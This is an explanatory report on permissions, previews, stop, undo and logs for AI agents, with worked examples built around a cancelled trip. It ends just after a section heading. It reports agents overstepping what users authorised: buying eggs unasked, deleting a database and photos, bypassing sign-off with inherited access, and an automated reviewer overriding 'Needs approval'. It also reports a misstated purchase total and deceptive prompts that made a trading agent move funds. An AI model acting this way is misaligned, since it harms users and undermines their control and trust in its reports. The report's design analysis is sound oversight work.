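# Permissions, previews, stop, undo and logs for AI agents that act beyond the current page

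## How an agent acts beyond the page its user is looking at

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through tools to reach a goal its user has set. A chatbot's mistake usually stays on the screen as text, but an agent's mistake can delete a file or send money to the wrong place, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*. To guard against this, an interface can offer permissions, previews, ways to stop and undo actions, and a log. How well these controls work depends on how the agent acts and how much of that the user can see.

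### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, the harness, does everything else, and a teaching page, Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, puts the division flatly: "The model never runs anything." Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the tools available.
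2. The model answers with either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do one thing, such as send an email or run a command.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out.
4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model, which may answer with another tool call.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the user and no further call.

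The mechanism can be very simple. The developer Simon Willison gives the example of a model that writes the name of a weather function, with a city in brackets, between two tags. The harness finds that string in the output, runs the function and adds the temperature to the conversation. A function that cancels bookings would work the same way.

Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, the time between the user's message and the agent's reply. The turn then ends with a short message, such as one saying the agent has added the file the user wanted. A coding agent's main product is often the changed files themselves, so a user who reads only the closing message has read the model's account of changes they haven't looked at.

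Tool calls go through the harness, so it can block, delay or record them regardless of what text the model has produced. Most of the controls in use are applied at this point. A connector lets an agent act in another service, such as mail or cloud storage, with the user's account, but that service, not the harness, controls what happens there. Codex has a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, networks or accounts the agent's actions can reach. Bolin writes that the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Outside tools, which usually connect through a standard called MCP (Model Context Protocol), have to enforce their own guardrails.

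Calls also differ in how much they do. A single shell command may do the work of fifty clicks, and Chen and colleagues observe that this makes each mistake more consequential, even though commands are often easier to log. A click means almost nothing without its context, yet it can confirm a destructive operation, so a harness that records only the click's screen position captures very little about what the agent did.

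### Where the actions happen

Anthropic offers a browser extension that puts its Claude model in a panel beside the page. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the extension can click, type, fill in forms and move between pages using the user's existing logins. It can also work across tabs and use connectors, and the user can start a task in a tab and finish it on a phone. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* lists the browser permissions that allow this, including one for organising the tabs Claude opens. Even within one browser window, much of the work may therefore happen outside the page the user is looking at.

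Some agents don't use the user's browser. In July 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* presented an agent with its own virtual computer. OpenAI has since retired that agent, and its *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs people to ChatGPT Work for long tasks and to a "cloud browser" for websites. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests tracking a package with information from a connected email account and a public tracking page. The user's own tabs need not change during this task. Codex, by contrast, runs commands and edits files directly on the user's machine.

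Agents can also act when nobody is there. O'Reilly's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes harnesses that run on a timer and start their own helper agents, or sub-agents. A year earlier, developers had to write and maintain scripts to do this, but products such as Codex and Claude Code now include the necessary pieces. An agent on a timer can start work while its user is asleep, and sub-agents can keep several loops running at once while the user talks to one of them.

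Long runs have a similar effect. Nielsen (2025), in *Slow AI*, compares agents that work for hours to batch computing in the punch-card era, when people handed in a job and came back the next morning. He describes returning to a finished research task after a day and struggling to remember what he had wanted from it.

The agent also has only a partial view. Chen and colleagues list the ways its picture of the software goes out of date: windows change, permission prompts appear after the plan is formed, and a tool's state may show up only after a call has succeeded. Users therefore can't assume that the agent sees what is going on.

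### A cancelled trip

Suppose a user has a hotel's booking page open and asks the agent in the side panel to cancel the trip. The agent cancels the booking, and the hotel charges a cancellation fee. The agent then moves an entry in the user's calendar, emails a colleague to say the trip is off, and deletes the folder of trip documents. Only the cancellation happens on the page the user is looking at. The four actions take at least four tool calls, and probably more, since the agent also has to find the calendar entry and the colleague's address.

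| Step | Where it happens | Can the user take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the booking | The hotel's site | No. The user can book again if a room is left, at the new price, and can ask for the fee back. |
| Move the calendar entry | The calendar, through a connector | Yes, though anyone who received a notice of the change has already seen it. |
| Email the colleague | The mail account, through a connector | Only if the mail service delays sending, and only for seconds. |
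| Delete the folder | Cloud storage or the user's disk | Yes, while the folder is in a trash that allows recovery. No, if the deletion was permanent. |

Gmail's Undo Send lets users cancel an email for 5 to 30 seconds after sending it, according to Skill Wiki's *Nielsen User Control*. An email that an agent sends through a connector may not get such a delay, depending on the service. If it does, a user looking at a hotel page would have to notice the email before the delay ends. After that, the user can only take a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action that can't be erased. In this case, the user would send a second email asking the recipient to ignore the first.

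The steps also depend on each other, so undoing each one separately might not restore the trip. The colleague may have given away the meeting slot by the time the correction arrives, and the deleted folder may have held the confirmation the user needs to dispute the fee.

The user may also not have asked for all four actions. Cancelling a trip plainly includes cancelling the hotel, but it might not include deleting the folder of documents, since many people keep receipts. An action is overreach if it goes beyond what the user asked for or would have authorised, whether or not it does damage. Deleting the folder is the most likely example here.

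### Controls before, during and after an action

Yocco (2026), in *Designing For Agentic AI*, arranges the controls by when they apply. Before the action, the user sees a preview of the plan and sets how much the agent may do alone, from only suggesting things to acting and reporting afterwards. In his main example, which resembles the cancelled trip, an airline cancels a flight and the agent lists four steps (cancel, rebook, tell the hotel, email the new itinerary) above buttons to proceed, edit the plan or take over by hand. Yocco's controls during the action are explanations and signals of confidence, which inform the user but don't stop the agent. A stop button also belongs at this stage. After the action, the user has a log and an undo button, with a visible deadline if the chance to undo expires.

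In this loop, "before" is the gap between the model's tool call and the moment the harness carries it out. An approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one pending action, belongs in that gap, as does an action preview, which shows what the action will change. A stop can prevent the next pass through the loop, but it can't recall a request that has already reached the hotel's server. Undo is a new action that can itself fail. If the user sees the booking page change to "cancelled" and immediately stops the agent, that may prevent the email and folder steps, but the fee is still due.

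Current products rely heavily on controls that apply before the agent acts. OpenAI designs its cloud browser to ask for confirmation when an action may be hard to undo or may create a financial, legal or account commitment. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes: one in which the user approves actions by hand, an automatic one with safety checks in the background, and one that skips both approvals and checks. Yocco would require a preview for any action that is irreversible, spends money or shares information with other people. By that test, the booking, the email and a permanent deletion each need a preview, and the calendar entry probably doesn't.

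For long runs, Nielsen proposes that the agent show a "run contract" with the expected time, a spending cap, a definition of "done" and a list of things it will not do. If the contract doesn't appear within a second, the agent starts work without waiting for approval, because the user may have left, but it holds back irreversible destructive actions until the user approves. This seems sensible and saves a lot of waiting, but someone must first work out which actions are destructive. Deleting a folder, for example, may or may not be, depending on where the folder goes.

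### Older design ideas

Much of this predates language models. Molich and Nielsen (1990), in *Improving a human-computer dialogue*, asked 77 designers and programmers to find the faults in a text-terminal telephone directory program, and on average they found 37 percent. The checklist behind the exercise included "Provide Clearly Marked Exits", because people often choose a function by mistake and need an obvious emergency exit that doesn't take them through a long dialogue. Nielsen (2023), in *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined*, dates his revised list to 1994, and the version in Aalto University's *Notes on Design and Theming* adds support for undo and redo. Cohoon (2026), a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, applies the principle to agents to justify stop buttons and version control of code.

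The 1990 exit doesn't fit agents perfectly, because it gets people out of a state that they entered themselves and can see. An agent may make the wrong choice itself, in a service that isn't on the screen. Nielsen's *Intent by Discovery* describes the user's change from operator to supervisor, a role that fails in different ways.

In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, took up software that acts on a guess about what its user wants. His test case, LookOut, read an email, estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz compares the expected value of acting with that of waiting. Let $b$ be the benefit of acting, compared with waiting, when the user does want the action, and $c$ the cost of acting when the user doesn't. Acting is then the better choice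 when

$$p > p^* = \frac{c}{b+c}$$

In an invented example for the trip, moving the calendar entry has a benefit of 0.5 if the user wants it and a harm of 0.1 if they don't, so the agent should act whenever $p$ is above about 17 percent. Permanently deleting the folder has a benefit of 0.1 and a harm of 0.9, which raises the threshold to 90 percent. Moving the folder to a recoverable trash instead reduces the harm to 0.1 and the threshold to 50 percent, so the agent needs less certainty when an action is easy to reverse.

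Besides acting or doing nothing, an agent can ask the user. Asking typically does less harm than an unwanted action but is less useful than doing the right thing without asking, so it is the best choice when the probability that the user wants the action is in a middle range. LookOut's users could set the upper and lower limits of that range.

LookOut's task was easier than a present-day agent's, though. It used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to answer one yes-or-no question. If it guessed wrong, the user only had to close a calendar window, and no appointment was added until the user saved it. An agent asked to cancel a trip has to make a separate decision at each step, and some wrong decisions cost money.

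Twenty years later, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed more than 150 design recommendations into 18 guidelines, eight of which map to Horvitz's principles. In one round of testing, 49 design practitioners checked the guidelines against 20 products. Several guidelines concern user control: a system should be easy to dismiss, its errors should be easy to correct, it should limit what it does when the user's goal is in doubt, and it should provide global settings for what it monitors and how it behaves. But the products were ones such as music recommenders, activity trackers and navigation apps, where a bad result is mostly an annoyance. None of the 18 guidelines calls for a preview of an action's effects or a lasting record of what the system did, and both matter much more when a system can take actions such as cancelling a hotel booking.

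### Five views on keeping control

Designers disagree about where on this timeline to put the user's attention, or a substitute for it. Some want the agent to ask before each consequential action, because only the user knows whether the folder is still needed. Others want it to show the whole plan first and let the user strike out a step, so that the user makes one decision instead of being interrupted four times. People who trust neither the model's judgement nor the user's patience prefer limits set in advance and enforced outside the model, so that a forbidden deletion fails whatever the model outputs. A fourth approach has a second model review each action and allow or block it in the user's place. The last lets the agent act without interruption and focuses on making its actions reversible, so that the user can restore a wrongly deleted folder in a minute.

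## Why users often cannot tell what an agent is able to do

All five approaches assume that somebody knows what the agent can do. A user who doesn't realise that the agent can delete folders has no reason to forbid it and won't check for a missing folder afterwards.

Most products have settings to control what an agent can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) covers 21 agents in production use as of April 2026. Sixteen had settings for the agent's scope, 15 asked for approval during the run, and 14 accepted policies written in advance. Such settings can still leave users with a wrong idea of what the agent can do, for several unrelated reasons, some much better documented than others.

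### The public record of failures

Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). The incidents came from two public repositories, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. The researchers searched for the names of known agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for "agent" and "bot" in titles, and found 979 records. They then removed 29 duplicates and another 255 records in which the subject wasn't an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure lay outside the agent's interaction with people.

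To build the categories, two of the researchers described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped the descriptions. The whole team then revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. The same two researchers independently coded 139 incidents to check their agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the kinds of failure, which is good for judgements of this sort. They divided the other 556 incidents between them.

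They also classified each incident as low or high autonomy. At low autonomy, the user takes part in each contribution the agent makes. At high autonomy, the agent leads, and the user only delegates, approves or observes.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Incidents | Of these, at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent reaches further or does more than the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
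| Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information comes from or whether a person checked it | 224 | 40 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
| Unclear agent role | Users don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it acts | 88 | 25 |
| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 |
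| No timely intervention | Users see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks | 54 | 5 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | A permission for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
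| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't work | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | The people affected can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 38 | 19 |

One incident can belong to several kinds, so the counts add up to more than 695.

Boundary violation is the largest group, with 38 percent of the incidents. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The group also includes an image generator that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot, which has little to do with accounts or permissions. During the revisions, the team also moved incidents in which users couldn't tell what the agent had access to into this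 group. The figure of 261 therefore doesn't separate people who didn't know the agent could do something from people who knew but hadn't asked for it.

Limited visibility accounts for only 5 percent. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe reported cases, not how often each failure occurs. This matters especially for limited visibility, because people can't report an action they never noticed. The team also checked a random sample of 280 records that its search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 in all, though none of the 23 needed a new category.

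### One permission covers many actions

A tool's name typically describes a kind of operation, but the harm depends on the details of each use. Many services grant access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user connect an outside program to an account without handing over the password. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that such a grant covers an operation like "transfer", while the user's task implies something much narrower, like transferring $100 to Bob. Unless the bank sets limits, a user who approves the grant has approved transfers of any size to anyone.

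Approving one tool at a time doesn't solve this. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes prompts that offer only "Allow" and "Always Allow" for tools connected through MCP. If the user picks "Always Allow" for an email tool, the agent may send any future email to anyone, with any attachment, without asking. In the trip example, a user could easily pick "Always Allow" just to send one message to one colleague.

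Calendars have the same problem. Sharma and Grossman (2026) note in *AC4A* that a user who wants an agent to create a single event has to grant it the entire calendar API, the full set of requests the calendar accepts from other programs. An agent that can move the trip entry can presumably also delete the year's other entries.

The stated purpose of a permission can mislead even a careful user who checks it. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent in the editor Cursor used an access token for the hosting service Railway to delete a company's production database and the backups. The token was issued for managing domains, but it also carried the authority to destroy production systems.

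### Some abilities only turn up during the run

A permission screen at the start of a task can only list permissions that someone has foreseen. In *Authorization use cases*, a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (an internet standards body), Chen (2026) observes that OAuth mainly assumes the user is present and approves a fixed set of permissions up front. An agent given an instruction like "plan my business trip" breaks it into many steps. Chen adds that the permissions it needs may become clear only as it plans and acts, and that it may pass sub-tasks to other agents. The user then has to keep track of a chain of agents, some of which they never chose.

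An agent can easily gain new abilities, because once a tool is added to the harness's list, the agent can use it from the next pass of the agent loop, whether or not the user sees a notice. Even a list that never changes can leave out much of what the agent can do if it includes a command line, because the agent can write its own scripts.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that found out what it could do by trying. While exploring a gym's booking API, it removed another member from a waitlist as a test. When someone asked it to undo this, it replied that it couldn't restore the member's place. A list of the agent's abilities written before the run would probably not have included removing other members.

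The evidence for this cause is weaker than for the others. Chen's draft describes what authorisation systems will have to handle, but it doesn't measure how often agents in current products gain abilities during a run.

### Access outlives the task

People grant access for a reason and then forget about it. Of the 44 incidents that Wang and colleagues filed under overextended authority, 28 involved agents with high autonomy. One happened at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. An engineer had elevated access for their own job, and Amazon's Kiro agent inherited it when fixing a bug, which let the agent bypass the two-person sign-off that production changes normally need. Anyone who relied on that rule was wrong about what Kiro could do. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, taking a service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours.

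Withdrawing access doesn't always work either. Microsoft Copilot went on returning stored content from more than 20,000 GitHub code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, even though the change looked complete to the owners.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested revocation in five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, ChatGPT in chat mode, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which controlled a remote browser. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account and, where the product allowed it, granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They gave the agent tasks under each available setting, then revoked the permission and tried the same tasks again.

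Researchers found no way within the Claude Cowork app to revoke its permission to read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions still had it when the user reopened them, contrary to what an on-screen warning suggested. The only ways they found to remove it were to use the operating system's own controls, where those exist, or to uninstall the app. Among 21 permission systems proposed in research and surveyed by Michael and Roesner, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

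### The setting on the screen may not be the rule in force

In the walkthrough, the Claude chatbot let users set each permission for a connected account to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". The researchers selected "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's console log showed a request with a field that marked approval as not required. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

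Michael and Roesner concluded that under this setting, a second model acting as an automated reviewer sometimes makes the decision without notifying the user. The user couldn't turn the reviewer off and keep the tool, because the only other settings were to allow everything or block everything. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

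The behaviour is defensible, since creating a draft is one of the least harmful email actions and the researchers had asked for an email. But someone who picks "Needs approval" to see every action beforehand can't tell which other actions the reviewer will let through. The researchers couldn't tell either, because the product's internal rules aren't public.

Among the other products, Codex had an explicit switch for automated review, off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session at once. ChatGPT in chat mode asked before every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. It freely did things there, such as opening Gmail, that needed permission in chat mode.

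OpenAI has since retired agent mode. The confirmations in its cloud browser let users approve or refuse some of the riskiest actions, but they appear during the run and don't show users beforehand what the browser can reach. Anthropic's browser extension has automatic checks as a separate mode that the user selects. This is clearer than the arrangement in the walkthrough, but the extension isn't the chatbot that the researchers tested. Vendors change these products often, so the findings about particular settings are best read as a record of mid-2026.

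Zhang and Wang's *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026), a study of how 18 web agents handle authorisation, found the same sort of mismatch in a wider group of products. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, the agents' permissions weren't fine-grained enough, and options to revoke them were missing or deceptive. Zhang and Wang also found a gap between the authorisation users select in the interaction and the broader authorisation that takes effect in the system. In the trip example, the user might let the agent read the hotel's confirmation email, while the mail connector has permission to read the entire mailbox. The user's answer may well guide what the agent does next, but it doesn't change what the connector permits.

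### Work in the background leaves nothing to watch

Even a user with accurate settings may not see what the agent is doing. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a case from February 2026, in which the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, he gave it permission to delete temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of her photographs, more than 15,000 of them. The agent used the command line, so the files never passed through the Trash.

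Claude reported the mistake itself. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot of its message, which explains that a script had run a forced delete on a folder that was supposed to be separate and empty but was actually the existing photo folder. Standard recovery tools and a Time Machine backup didn't help. Apple support then pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, which he used to recover the photos. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* treats the deletion as an allegation and lists only one press report, so the story rests mostly on Davidov's own posts and screenshot.

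By his account, Davidov had agreed to let the agent delete one kind of file, but it was able to delete much more. He also couldn't see which files it was removing. Showing him the command probably wouldn't have helped much. The script treated the folder as empty, so a preview written by the agent might well have described the removal of an empty folder. If the harness had instead read the folder's contents from the disk just before the deletion and listed them, Davidov would have seen thousands of photographs.

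Queued actions can be just as hard to see. In another of the incidents, an attacker got into the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet.

Half of the 38 incidents happened at low autonomy, so this problem isn't limited to long unattended runs. In one of these low-autonomy incidents, an Amazon Alexa speaker recorded a Portland couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple learned of it only when the employee told them.

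### What users expect

Whether any of this surprises users depends on what they expected in the first place, and researchers know less about that. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, reviewed 11 agents, interviewed eight practitioners and drew up 21 considerations for design. Four concern the user's mental model, meaning the user's own picture of how the agent works:

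- what kinds of task the agent can perform, and what controls it supports
- how the user and the agent each act on the interface
- how far the agent's scope extends, within the app, across the device and into outside services
- what risks it brings, including its access to personal data.

They then asked 20 users of such agents to complete six tasks, in either holiday rentals or online shopping, with a mock agent that a researcher operated behind the scenes. The team coded 612 remarks, and all fitted the existing list. This is reasonable support for using the list as a checklist, but the study didn't measure how accurate the participants' expectations were. A 90-minute session with a mock agent is also a poor test of whether people remember access they granted months ago.

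In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that conventional permission models don't suit agents that execute tasks automatically. They ran a user study of which factors influence people's permission decisions, and they propose a system that predicts those decisions. Such a system could spare people many prompts, but it would also add another set of rules that users can't see unless the interface shows the predicted permissions.

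Users can't reliably find out what an agent can do by asking it. Snapchat's My AI told one user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's, which Wang and colleagues count as a boundary violation. A model generates its answer about its own permissions as it does any other text. The harness and the connected services apply the actual permissions, so a reliable display has to take its information from them.

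### What a display of the agent's reach would contain

*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on property and agency in the age of AI agents, lists what the user should know: which agent has access, which data it can see, how long the access lasts, which actions it may take and which of those need separate confirmation. Revoking access should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any pending actions, while leaving the user's account open.

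The table below shows how such a display might look for the cancelled trip. The settings are invented, but they use the kind of broad permissions that Sharma and Grossman criticise, as does *Options, Not Clicks*.

| Account | What the task needs | What the agent can do | When access ends | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel site, through the user's login | Cancel one booking | Make, change or cancel any booking and charge the saved card. It asks before each of these. | At the end of this task | Remove the site from the browser extension's permissions |
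| Calendar, through a connector | Move one entry | Read, create, change and delete every entry. It doesn't ask. | No end date | Disconnect the calendar in the agent's settings |
| Mail, through a connector | Send one message to one colleague | Read all mail and send anything to anyone. It doesn't ask, because the user chose "Always Allow" in March. | No end date | Change the setting to "Ask", or disconnect the mail account |
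| Cloud storage, through a connector | Nothing, unless the user wants the trip folder deleted | Read, move and permanently delete any file. An automated reviewer decides. | No end date | Disconnect the storage account, which also ends access from older sessions |

The most useful part of the display is the difference between what the task needs and what the agent can do. Showing only what the task needs would falsely reassure the user about at least three of the four accounts. The display also can't be more precise than the permissions. For example, it can't truthfully show that the agent may move only the trip entry unless the harness or the calendar service enforces that limit.

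The column on what the agent can do also has to show who approves an action. For the cloud storage, "Needs approval" would be accurate only if it also stated that a model gives the approval. The display also has to update during the run, adding a row when the agent gains a connector or passes work to another agent, and listing actions that are still waiting.

A product also needs to check that its "disconnect" button works. Michael and Roesner repeated a task after revoking the permission to see whether the agent would fail, and a product could run a similar check. It could send a harmless request with the old credentials, such as one to read the calendar's name, and report that access has ended only after the calendar service rejects it. The check would also have to cover old sessions, given what happened with Cowork's folders.

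Four rows are easy to read, but a user with thirty connectors would probably skip the whole table. It would be better to put the accounts where the agent's access most exceeds what the task needs at the top. For the trip, the user would then see the cloud storage first, where the agent's unrequested actions could do the most damage, and could disconnect it before the agent starts. Showing only the accounts that the task needs would shorten the table, but it would leave out the cloud storage.

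## Ask the user before each consequential action

In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), journalist Geoffrey Fowler describes how OpenAI's Operator bought eggs when he had only asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He logged the agent in to his grocery delivery accounts, which also let it use the credit cards stored there. It found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app notified him of a purchase. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, but it reported the total to him as $19.68.

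OpenAI's rules already required Operator to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. OpenAI told Fowler it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and promised better detection of cases where the model should ask by default. This suggests that the confirmation appeared only if the model produced it. If so, the misjudgement that led to the purchase could also stop the model from asking for confirmation. A harness that holds every payment until the user answers is more dependable, provided it can detect payments.

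### What only the user knows

If the agent had asked at the checkout, Fowler could have refused in a few seconds. The general argument for asking is that an agent's instructions leave out much of what the user wants. Wang and colleagues' survey of 21 production agents gives the example of deleting all the temporary files in a project. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works, which a list of forbidden commands can't capture. They argue that some of the missing information isn't in the model's prompt, so even a perfect model couldn't recover it. In the example of the cancelled trip, the user may need the folder of documents for an expense claim they haven't mentioned.

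Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which coding agents that could ask for clarification completed up to 74 percent more tasks than agents that couldn't. They also argue that users state their intent directly when they approve an action, whereas a second model would have to infer it.

Both points need some qualification. An agent that can read the user's mail may find the expense policy itself, so better models with more context can remove some of the ambiguity. And clicking "Allow" shows what the user intends only if the user understood the request. Wang and colleagues accept this, and note that one coding task can trigger dozens of prompts, which turns users into "OK-button machines". Their remaining evidence is that, as of April 2026, most of the products asked for approval during a run and none relied on a model to infer intent. By that summer, Michael and Roesner had found commercial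 agents in which a second model made some of the approval decisions.

The stronger argument seems to be that some actions are irreversible. Nobody can take back a sent email or a permanent deletion, so the user's knowledge is useful only if the agent asks for it first.

Asking for permission is also different from asking for information. An agent needs information if it can't tell which of two files called final_report.pdf the user means, and permission if it is about to delete a file permanently. A user who answers "the March one" when the agent asks about a trip folder has identified the folder but hasn't agreed to its deletion. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask, scores the two kinds of request separately. It includes 48 matched pairs of scenarios that vary features such as whether a deleted file goes to the trash or disappears for good. A model that takes reversibility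 into account should act less often when the deletion is permanent.

### The email that students wanted to see first

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) tested what people want an agent to ask about. Twenty students at Virginia Tech each gave five tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, among other things.

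| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

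Students trusted the agent least with the email task, and this was by far the task where they most wanted to approve its actions. The submission check had higher stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of graded work, but students rated it much like the low-stakes tasks. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people want a prompt. The email went to another person and couldn't be unsent, whereas a student could check which file the agent chose before submitting anything.

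They call the students' reaction "delegation regret", which means the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation. All 20 students said the missing confirmation was the riskiest part of the email task, and 18 wanted a preview. The reaction was milder in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had written a file to their folder.

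The term is slightly misleading for the email, because the task was to have the agent write and send it. One student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send the message, but still wanted it to stop first in case they wished to add or remove something. This is reasonable, because someone who authorises an agent to send an email at the start of a run can't yet approve what the agent will write.

The study is weaker evidence about irreversibility itself. OpenClaw sent the email, but in the submission check it only gave advice, so the comparison also reflects the difference between acting and advising. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ in several ways. The email task also had the lowest success score, which may explain some of the lost trust, but probably not why nearly everyone wanted to be asked for approval.

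All the participants were computer science undergraduates at one university, and none had used a comparable agent. They did the tasks in the same order, with invented documents and a test email account. The version of OpenClaw they used sent emails without showing them first, so the result partly reflects that product's design. Pochampally and colleagues expect people with less technical experience and real accounts to want approval at least as much. That is plausible, but the wish may also fade with use. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

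### When asking pays

A simple rule can separate the email from the file search. Let $p$ be the probability that the user would refuse the action if asked, $L$ the loss if it goes ahead anyway, and $c$ the cost of the interruption. Acting without asking has an expected loss of $pL$. Asking costs $c$ every time but, if the user answers correctly, prevents the loss. The agent should therefore ask when

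$$pL > c$$

Suppose $p$ is 2 percent, $L$ is 60 minutes of the user's time and $c$ is a quarter of a minute. The expected loss from not asking is 1.2 minutes per action, almost five times as long as asking takes. Over 100 such actions, the prompts would take 25 minutes and prevent two mistakes that would take 120 minutes to fix. With these values of $L$ and $c$, asking saves time as long as the user would refuse more than one request in 240.

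The user would still approve 98 of those 100 requests, so most of the prompts would feel pointless, and a product team looking at the approval rate might well remove them. But a high approval rate doesn't show that a prompt is unnecessary unless the loss it guards against is also small.

The table applies the rule to the cancelled trip. The numbers are invented, and the interruption again costs a quarter of a minute.

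| Action | Chance of refusal | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the hotel booking | 2% | 60 minutes | 1.2 minutes | Yes |
| Move the calendar entry | 5% | 2 minutes | 0.1 minutes | No |
| Email the colleague | 10% | 15 minutes | 1.5 minutes | Yes |
| Move the folder to the trash | 40% | 0.5 minutes | 0.2 minutes | No |
| Delete the folder permanently | 40% | 300 minutes | 120 minutes | Yes |

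The agent doesn't ask before moving the folder to the trash, even though the user would object 40 percent of the time, because restoring it takes only half a minute. But the user can restore the folder only if they notice it's missing before the trash is emptied. After that, the loss is the same as for permanent deletion. Skipping the prompt makes sense only if the agent also tells the user where the folder went.

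The rule leaves out Horvitz's third choice, doing nothing, which is better when a refusal is nearly certain.

It also assumes that the user refuses every action they would object to. If they catch only a fraction $q$ of the bad ones, asking is worthwhile when $qpL > c$. For the hotel booking, $q$ has to be above about 21 percent. Extra prompts can lower $q$. If a stream of harmless requests cuts the user's catch rate from 80 to 40 percent, the expected saving from the hotel prompt falls from 0.96 to 0.48 minutes. The harmless requests then not only take time to answer but also make the important prompt less useful. The user's absence also raises $c$, since the agent may have to wait all night for an answer unless it can continue with other steps.

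Relying on the agent's estimate of $p$ is also difficult, because an agent that has misread the request will underestimate the chance of a refusal in the very cases where it should ask. If Operator had treated "find" as "buy", it would have put Fowler's chance of refusing close to zero. It is probably safer for the harness to ask about fixed classes of action, such as payments, messages to other people and permanent deletions, whatever the model's estimate. The students' ratings suggest similar classes.

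### Failing to ask and asking needlessly

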